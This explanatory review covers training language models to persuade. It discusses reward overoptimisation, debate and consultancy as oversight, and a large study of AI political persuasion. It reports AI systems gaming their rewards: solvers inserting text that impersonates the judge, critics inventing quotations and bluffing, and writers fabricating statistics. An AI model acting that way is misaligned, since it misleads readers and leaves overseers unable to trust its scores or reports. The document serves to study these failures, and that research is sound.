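*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate judge to exploit. Removing the judge doesn't remove the errors, because they are in the preference data the writer learns from.

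Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model the true gain can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, p the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the writer further can't raise the ceiling. Habernal and Gurevych's 16,000 pairs cover 32 topics. If comparisons on one topic tell the judge nothing about the others, p is 1/32 and the useful budget ends at about 6.9 nats. Doubling the dataset would add only 0.7.

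Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 99% of the variation in peak quality for their smallest judge, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the rule's exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their "true" quality scores also came from a large reward model.

In both studies, the curve measures the gap between a trained score and its source of labels. Gao and colleagues say that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. More data brings a judge closer to its labellers, so if they reward invented statistics, the judge will do so more reliably.

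### Paying for length

The best-known systematic error involves length. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a helpfulness judge learned to write long answers of lower quality. The judge had learned from upvotes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Gao and colleagues also saw trained writers produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

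Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge trained on ordinary answers can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Length stops being a reliable sign when a writer adds words without adding information. The same problem can arise in persuasive writing, because an argument that covers more objections usually needs more words.

Penalising length, as Han and colleagues did, removes one easy way to score, but training still rewards the writer for finding others. In the 2024 work on direct alignment, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. The smaller models in that work also relied more on length.

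### Which flaws a writer finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a writer will exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which. They used GRPO to train a small writer on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they tested the judges on 14 kinds of answer that contained no mathematical work but that some judges would still mark correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting writer produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and they called the product exposure.

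In 12 of the 36 main runs, the writer learned to exploit a flaw, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That was also the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In a separate test, one judge accepted one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time and another kind 61% of the time. The writer exploited the second kind because it initially produced that kind several times as often.

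A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether writers would exploit it. One judge was right 98% of the time on these answers and a related judge 93%, but on hard problems writers exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which may be because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. On the easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly two thirds of answers, so each accepted answer received a normalised value of about 0.7 to 0.8. On the hard problems, they accepted about a fifth, and the value was 1.7 to 2.0. A successful trick therefore received a larger reward on hard problems, where most honest attempts failed.

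Lyu and colleagues had to plant the bad habits because their untouched writer gave worthless answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760, far too rarely for training to find them. Runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. This supports the builders' side of the dispute, at least for maths, because a flawed judge is harmless if the writer never finds the flaw. In persuasion, the bad habits can be common before training starts. Wei and colleagues counted about one fabricated claim per game in the untrained writer's Old Bailey games, and the number grew with training. The product rule has so far been tested only on one small writer with pass-or-fail maths judges, but if it carries over to persuasion, we should expect fabrication to be among the first exploits a writer learns.

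### Receivers that are easy to move

A writer rewarded for shifting beliefs can exploit a receiver that changes its mind for bad reasons. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured this weakness in GPT-4o with a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The model got 56% of the answers right at first, 27% after three rounds of argument for a wrong answer, and 94% after three rounds of argument for the right one.

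These figures can support either side. Arguments for the truth overturned 85% of wrong answers, while misleading ones overturned 51% of right ones. This suggests that truth made an argument more persuasive to the receiver, although the receiver may have been less sure of the answers it got wrong. But a writer usually has to argue for the position it is given, and if that position is false, a receiver that yields half the time will still reward the writer often enough for it to learn from. The title of Bozdag and colleagues' August 2026 paper, *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs*, connects this weakness with training.

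Model judges that score answers rather than report a change in opinion have a similar problem. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording raised judges' scores for wrong maths answers, mostly by small amounts. Small increases can still be enough to teach a writer to use such wording, because GRPO enlarges slight differences when all the candidates have similar scores. Even without training, best-of-k selection can make flawed arguments seem more credible to other models, according to *When collaboration fails* (2026).

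People might not be persuaded by the same things as model judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change a reader's mind with whether it had changed real readers' minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement. An invented study is a sign of credibility, so a model receiver may reward text like that in the worked example too highly. A writer trained on that reward would mislead people who share the receiver's error, and would be less persuasive to people who don't than its score suggests. Wen and colleagues regard misleading people as the more harmful outcome, because people can reject output that they recognise as bad.

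### Whether a penalty, an early stop or more judges would be enough

Engineers have known about overoptimisation for years, and standard precautions include raising the KL penalty, stopping training before quality falls, and averaging several judges. A defender of persuasiveness rewards can fairly say that the worked example looks alarming only at low values of β, which a careful team wouldn't use.

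A higher penalty holds the inventions back, to 23% at β = 1, but it equally holds back good habits that earn the same reward. Suppose the writer answers the reader's main objection in 10% of its arguments, and the judge gives one extra point for this too. That habit would also rise only to 23%, and no value of β would let it spread while stopping the inventions. Gao and colleagues likewise found that adding a penalty did not improve true quality at any given KL and had the same effect as stopping training sooner, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

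Stopping early works if someone can tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues could tell by checking against the large model. A team training a persuasive writer would need people to check facts during the run, which none of the teams in the previous section did. The stop may also be hard to time, because in Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation began sooner when a flaw was more exposed. A writer that often invents evidence may therefore begin inventing more of it in the same early steps that bring the useful improvements.

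Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five judges trained on the same labels each give the invented statistic an extra point, the average and minimum bonus are both one point. If one of the five can check the figure and gives no extra point, taking the minimum removes the incentive. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

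Blocking flaws one at a time did little in Lyu and colleagues' tests. When they rejected the first exploited pattern by rule, the writer moved to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Using a better judge did work. One of their seven judges, built specifically to verify answers, accepted each kind of worthless answer on no more than 0.4% of problems, and no writer exploited it in any run. That judge had a correct answer to compare with each attempt, which a judge of arguments about congestion charging does not have.

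## The case that an opponent keeps persuasion tied to truth

An opponent could partly make up for the lack of an answer key. Someone arguing against congestion charging has good reason to notice that the figure in argument C appears nowhere in the background notes, and to tell the judge. On this view, persuasion is dangerous mainly when nobody argues back, so the remedy is to train a second writer to persuade the same judge of the opposite.

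In the earlier example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three arguments and β = 0.5, training gave C, the argument with the invented figure, a 66% share. Suppose an opponent exposes the figure as invented half the time, and an exposed argument scores −2. C's average score then drops to 0 and its share falls to 3%. The share of B, which uses a supplied figure, rises from 27% to 76%.

But if the opponent can also convince the judge, half the time, that B's genuine figure is invented, B averages −0.5, and the trained writer produces argument A, which has no figures to attack, 74% of the time. B falls to 14%, and C, at 12%, is slightly more common than it was before training. This opponent discourages evidence in general. An opponent helps only if false claims are easier to attack than true ones.

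### The 2018 claim and its conditions

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them said the most true and useful things. That model wins and the other loses.

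Suppose two models are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second answers Bali. The first then argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each model picks the reply that most damages its rival's case, so the judge only has to assess the point where the exchange ends instead of weighing everything that could be said about both places.

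A mathematical example shows how much an opponent could help a judge with limited abilities. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add, subtract and test whether one number at a time is prime. The model must also state how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

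Irving and colleagues show that when two debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They present this result as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

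The argument depends on the honest player being able to find the flaw in a lie, and on training reaching that level of play and staying there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to point out lies, so a model that starts lying again wins for a while. The original theory also assumed that the honest player could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest player needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest player can still take exponentially many.

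The judge has to get the last step right and give up a prior belief when the argument requires it, which people often fail to do. Some evidence must also be impossible to fake. As Irving and colleagues put it, debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Cases built from many weak pieces of evidence are even harder, because a flaw in one piece may matter very little.

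Finally, the players choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no player has to lie. In persuasion training, the writer usually has to argue for whatever claim the prompt contains, even if it is false.

### One writer or two

Researchers call the one-sided arrangement consultancy. A single writer, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two writers argue for different answers to the same judge. The belief-shift systems described earlier are closer to consultancy. ToMAP's receiver argues back, but it is not rewarded for finding errors.

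In consultancy,

judge accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If a consultant is assigned the right answer half the time and always wins, the judge is right only 50% of the time. Training that makes right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount doesn't change the judge's accuracy. In debate, accuracy is how often the writer with the right answer wins. A trick that works equally well for any answer tends to cancel out, because both writers can use it.

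*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements on hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers. The writers could read the story, but the judge could not. Software marked quotations that matched the story as verified, and the judge was told to trust only those. Transcripts in both arrangements had a 900-word limit.

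Khan and colleagues used best-of-k selection to make the writers more persuasive, with k = 16 in the main comparison. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story either, chose among the arguments.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. By the formula above, the model judge in consultancy accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

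Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and found that the more persuasive ones led judges to the right answer more often, including judges that had played no part in the selection. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, led judges to the right answer less often. One explanation they offer is that the models' earlier training had made them good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their defense of wrong answers had more room to improve.

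The optimization pressure in this experiment was mild, though. By the bound given earlier, picking the best of 16 arguments shifts the output distribution at most 1.8 nats from the original writer's.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the writer itself by having copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debate the same kind of question. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate determined which was better for its side. A variant of direct preference optimisation then made the better speeches more likely. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the unmodified model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

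Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward never used the correct answers. Consultancy training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50% and left accuracy unchanged, so right and wrong answers probably both became more convincing, by roughly 14 points each.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The trained consultant quoted less, though that result was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The correlation between success with the training judge and success with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, apparently because the consultant had learned what worked on one particular judge.

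This is good evidence that opposition helps, but weaker evidence for Irving and colleagues' explanation. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer and neither able to see the other's speech. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a lone consultant. So most of the benefit came from reading a case for each answer rather than from the writers refuting each other.

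Both experiments used the same reading test and models that are now several generations old. Results on that test were also mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier one- and two-turn debates between people had not significantly improved accuracy.

### Debate under long training

Overoptimisation usually appears after many steps of reinforcement learning, which neither 2024 experiment attempted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained for many steps in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. Their paper used competition mathematics, with no hidden text and no assigned answers.

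One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as the solver and then argued against it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge. It read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six went to the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's weights never changed. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

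On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the reward came from a model judge that read only the solution, 74.7% when the judge also read a critique, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the solution-only judge and the answer key.

The two-point gain is small, but the critic also kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to impersonate others. A team training a persuasive writer would value the stable accuracy, because without fact-checkers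 the team can't tell when to stop training.

Some of the stability may reflect slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had probably changed less by any given step. That would delay exploitation whatever the critic did. But delay doesn't fully explain the stability, because the runs continued well past the point where accuracy levelled off, at around 40% of the steps.

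The comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Their other controls help show what the critic contributes. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The solver exploited this judge sooner than it exploited a judge that saw only one. This result qualifies the lesson from the side-by-side consultants, who always defended different answers. Two solutions written to please the same judge may share a flaw, with no critic to point it out. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic and solver must train together.

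*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found no clear benefit from strengthening the critic. The researchers used selection in place of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and weaker open models judged the pairs. They could then work out how a solver and a critic would fare under different amounts of selection. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the effect. But selecting the most damaging critiques changed the solver's accuracy by no more than the margin of error.

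The sample was small (28 questions in the main analysis), and the solvers were optimized far less than they would be in a long training run. A fixed critic may be enough when a solver only picks from its own drafts, but fail when the solver has thousands of training updates to learn what the critic misses.

### When the opponent exploits the judge

The critic's reward is also a persuasiveness reward. It earns whatever the solver loses, whether or not the solution is wrong.

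Early on, Kenton and colleagues let critiques be any length. The critiques grew long, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. The published runs kept critiques between 50 and 150 words, which balanced the game but stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. The prompt told most critics to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. They often did so early in training but rarely by the end. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

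They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible reasoning to fewer than fifty words. The critic, whose job was to expose fabrication, began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. These tactics easily swayed the judge, even though it had the solution and could have checked the quotations.

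Letting the solver write a rebuttal helped the weakened judge produce nearly the same solver accuracy as the normal judge did without one, although the rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations. Other evidence on rebuttals is mixed. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports no benefit.

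Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic was more successful. That team also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an easier set of problems and, in the main runs, a small Llama judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

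Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic and less accurate than one trained on the correct answers, though these were single runs. This is probably because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose hostile critiques cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 60% to 5% (invented figures). The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still 25 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, compared with 30 before, so the solver's incentive to be correct is almost as strong.

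Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems before training, so they had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems in the DeepMind experiment were harder, so both the solver and the critic could still learn something besides rhetoric.

People who only want good solutions could accept a dishonest critic and discard its critiques. A dishonest critic is more worrying when the product is a persuasive writer. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the solver and the critic share weights, so the model that learned to solve problems also learned, under a different prompt, to invent quotations. Their experiments don't test whether this behavior carries over from one role to the other.

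The judge's ability matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic puzzles, without training them. A critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's position instead of simply repeating it.

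Being right isn't always enough to convince a judge either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests a similar limitation, which is a problem for training runs that rely on model judges.

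Better theory hasn't yet removed these problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a newer form of the game in which an estimator assesses the arguments. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives were still misaligned.

### Questions without an answer key

Khan and colleagues say that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, the writer with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the original couldn't tell. A similar problem arises when a writer invents a study to support congestion charging. The opponent can call the study invented, but the first writer can insist that it is real, and the judge has only their two assertions to compare.

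Some persuasion tasks come with material that an opponent could point to. In the Old Bailey game, a defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could show that the prosecutor had added to it. Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text, but that doesn't solve the problem for other tasks. A mathematical solution contains most of what a reader needs to check it, while an argument about traffic relies on facts that aren't on the page.

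Political and moral questions pose a further problem because there may be no correct verdict for the judge to reach. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that one can believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where a judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to give it up. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk when there is no objective answer.

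Researchers mostly avoid subjective questions because, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains, experiments on them can show that a debate changed people's beliefs, but not that it improved their judgement. The one exception it mentions measured debaters' persuasiveness relative to their own beliefs. This appears to be *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), whose title gives the result. That is mildly encouraging for honesty, but a model's beliefs about politics don't establish which answers are correct.

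An opponent could still be useful on questions that are partly about values, such as whether cities should charge drivers, because it can challenge factual claims, including whether a cited study exists. A writer who expects a challenge has a reason to leave out what it can't defend. Debate might therefore reduce fabrication without ever settling who is right. The experiments described here score final answers or verdicts, so they don't measure any such reduction.

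They also treat the verdict, or the solver's answer, as the goal, whereas persuasion training is meant to produce the text itself. If both writers in a debate invent a statistic and neither can prove the other's false, the two may cancel out in the judge's decision, and the judge may still pick the better case, but the invented statistics remain in the text. Someone who later asks the trained model for an argument will read only one side, without an opponent's reply.

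## Whether higher scores mean more persuaded people, and at what cost in accuracy

ToMAP and the other belief-shift systems learned to persuade language models, and nobody tested them on people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a much larger test with people. Across three experiments, UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political positions. The headline count of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 individuals.

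Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that was instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between the two groups, in percentage points.

### A judge trained on changes of mind

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to create a reward model. The model was trained to predict, from a conversation up to some point, how far the person's opinion would move.

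In the later experiments, this reward model chose every reply. When a participant sent a message, the writer drafted 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model read the conversation so far with each candidate added and predicted the change in belief. The participant saw only the candidate with the highest prediction, and the process began again with their next message. Suppose someone objects that congestion charging hurts poorer drivers. One draft sympathises, and the judge predicts a shift of 6 points. Another says that most low-income commuters take the bus, and the judge predicts 9, so the participant reads that one. (The drafts and numbers are invented.)

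This judge combines two of the rewards described earlier. Like the Project Debater scorer, it is trained to make predictions, but it predicts a measured change in people's beliefs. Participants gave their opinion only before and after the whole conversation, so a reply could also score well because it made a later one more persuasive. Under ToMAP's turn-by-turn reward, a reply earned no credit for that.

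The method repeats best-of-k selection at every turn and leaves the writer's weights unchanged, so every reply is one the writer could have produced anyway. The results can therefore show which of a model's ordinary replies persuade people and what else those replies have in common, but not what a model would learn to write over thousands of training updates. The selection pressure is still not negligible, because it accumulates across replies. With 12 candidates, the KL ceiling is 1.57 nats for one reply and about 11 nats for a conversation with seven replies, roughly the average length.

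Hackenburg and colleagues also tried imitation by fine-tuning models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. In the second experiment, they applied selection, imitation, both or neither to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. They then tried selection alone on commercial models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively.

### What selection gained

Selection added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3 on the open models (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). It added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8 on the commercial models. Imitation added 0.26 points on the open models, which is indistinguishable from zero, and combining it with selection did no better than selection alone.

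The table gives the persuasive effect of each model, in percentage points over the control group.

| Writer | Candidates per reply | Without selection | With selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
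| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

According to the paper's abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That matches the first row of the table, where the score rose from 5.93 to 8.97 for the smallest model, which also had the lowest starting score. The gain was 28% for the larger Llama, 32% for the two Llamas together and about 6% for the commercial models.

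In the first row, the 8-billion-parameter model with selection persuaded people more than a model with fifty times as many parameters did without it, and at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest hardware could build such a system if they had the conversations needed to train the judge.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained so little because their candidate replies were too similar, which left the judge little to choose from. This fits how selection works, since halving the spread of the candidates' scores halves the expected gain. Adding candidates has a smaller effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, so going from 12 candidates to 20 adds only about 15% to the expected gain. The second experiment also had far fewer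 conversations with commercial models than the third, so its slightly negative results may be noise.

The method could probably produce larger gains than these. The experimenters assigned the writer one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation, and the judge could choose only among replies written under that strategy, so it couldn't, for example, choose a list of figures over a personal story. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a judge free to choose between strategies would do better.

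The reason imitation failed is less clear. Conversations that succeeded may often have involved people who were already wavering. Almost any reply would have persuaded them, so a model trained to copy these transcripts learns little from them. A reward model can average over thousands of such cases. Han and colleagues found a similar result when the receivers were models.

Giving the reward model information about the participant made selection slightly more effective. In a random half of conversations, the model was also given the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and details such as age and party. This added about 0.9 points to the effect of selection on the open models. In the third experiment, it added 0.35 points to the commercial models' effect, which could easily be due to chance.

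These results don't show how long the extra persuasion lasts. When the experimenters contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, but those conversations took place before the reward model existed.

### Information density

To find out what made some conversations more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each one. They call this count information density, though it is a total for the whole conversation rather than a rate. A model that writes longer messages will therefore usually score higher. Using GPT-4o, they counted 466,769 claims in all. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

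The number of claims varied widely across the eight strategies. In the third experiment, a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible led to about 4 claims per conversation. A prompt to give facts and evidence led to 22 claims and moved people 2.8 points further than the basic prompt. A prompt based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's views before arguing, led to 2 claims and moved people 3.5 points less than the basic prompt.

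Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The experimenters assigned the strategies at random, so this is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it rests on eight prompts that differ in more than their number of claims. The estimated correlation is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Telling the model to show that other people agree went against the pattern, producing 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but persuading people slightly less.

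Selection also raised the count by 1.15 claims on the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that increase would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection gained, so the judge's scores must also have depended on something besides the number of claims.

Some of that may come from how informative a reply feels. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had learned a lot. Selection raised this rating by 3.28 points on the open models, and across strategies each additional point was associated with 0.40 more points of persuasion. That would account for 1.3 of the 2.32 points. This reasoning is less secure, because changing their minds may itself lead people to say they learned a lot. But the judge may have learned to favour replies that seem informative over replies with more checkable content.

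### The effect on accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings. Across all conversations, 81% of claims counted as accurate.

Selection made the open models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points without making the models more persuasive. It also slightly increased the number of claims, by 0.42 per conversation, so making more claims doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The models may have learned to be more accurate from the transcripts, many of which came from the more accurate GPT-4o.

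A drop of 2.22 points sounds small, but it understates how many more false statements a person reads, since selection also adds claims. Suppose a model makes 5 claims in a conversation and 75% are accurate, which gives 1.25 false ones. With selection it makes 6.15 claims and 72.8% are accurate, which gives 1.67. The number of false claims has risen by a third, and most of the rise comes from the longer list of claims. (The starting values are invented, and the changes are those measured.)

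On the commercial models in the third experiment, selection raised persuasion by 0.80 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.30 (interval for the change: −1.08 to +0.47). The abstract says that where the methods raised persuasiveness, "they also systematically decreased factual accuracy". For selection, that holds on the two open models but isn't established on the commercial ones.

A conversation without checkable claims has no accuracy score, so about a quarter of the conversations with open models drop out of the comparison. Selection makes claims more common, so it may add conversations to the comparison that would otherwise have had none. Part of the 2.22 points could come from this change in which conversations are scored.

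The prompt to use facts and evidence lowered accuracy much more. The table shows each model in the third experiment, first under the other seven strategies and then under this one. The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the averages, of the share of claims added by the prompt that were accurate.

| Writer | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect | Accuracy of added claims |
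|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 | 28% |

The more claims a model made, the less accurate the additional ones were. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model packing in more information may run out of facts it knows reliably and start producing weaker material. The table fits this explanation well. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5, the newer GPT-4o and Grok-3 made very different numbers of claims, but each made only about 16 or 17 accurate ones. Four models aren't enough to confirm the explanation, since they differ in many other ways.

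The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. Both differences are larger than any the persuasiveness reward produced. OpenAI changed the model's training between the two versions, but nobody outside the company knows how, and there is no sign that it was training for political persuasion.

### Whether false claims persuade better

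The link between persuasion and error has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, perhaps because a writer can invent exactly the figure an argument needs. Or making more claims might persuade people better and also introduce more errors. The distinction matters for training because, in the first case, a persuasiveness reward would specifically reinforce lying.

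Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy makes a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, though the fall could be due to chance. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasiveness rather than a cause of it.

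The result points that way, but the test was weak because the model barely complied with the instruction. The information prompt produced about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so the 2.51-point increase in false claims amounts to roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if a false claim added twice as much persuasion as a true one (0.60 points rather than 0.30), the instruction would have added less than 0.1 points. That effect would have been too small to detect, because the experiment's margin of error was about a point either way.

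In a second analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used every condition in the three experiments, predicting the average change of opinion in each from its total number of claims and its number of inaccurate ones. With the total held fixed, they never found a significant positive effect of a larger number of inaccurate claims. This analysis covers a much wider range of accuracy than the fabrication prompt did, and it is the better reason to doubt that false claims are especially persuasive. The table also suggests this, since GPT-4.5 with the information prompt was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o and 10 points more accurate.

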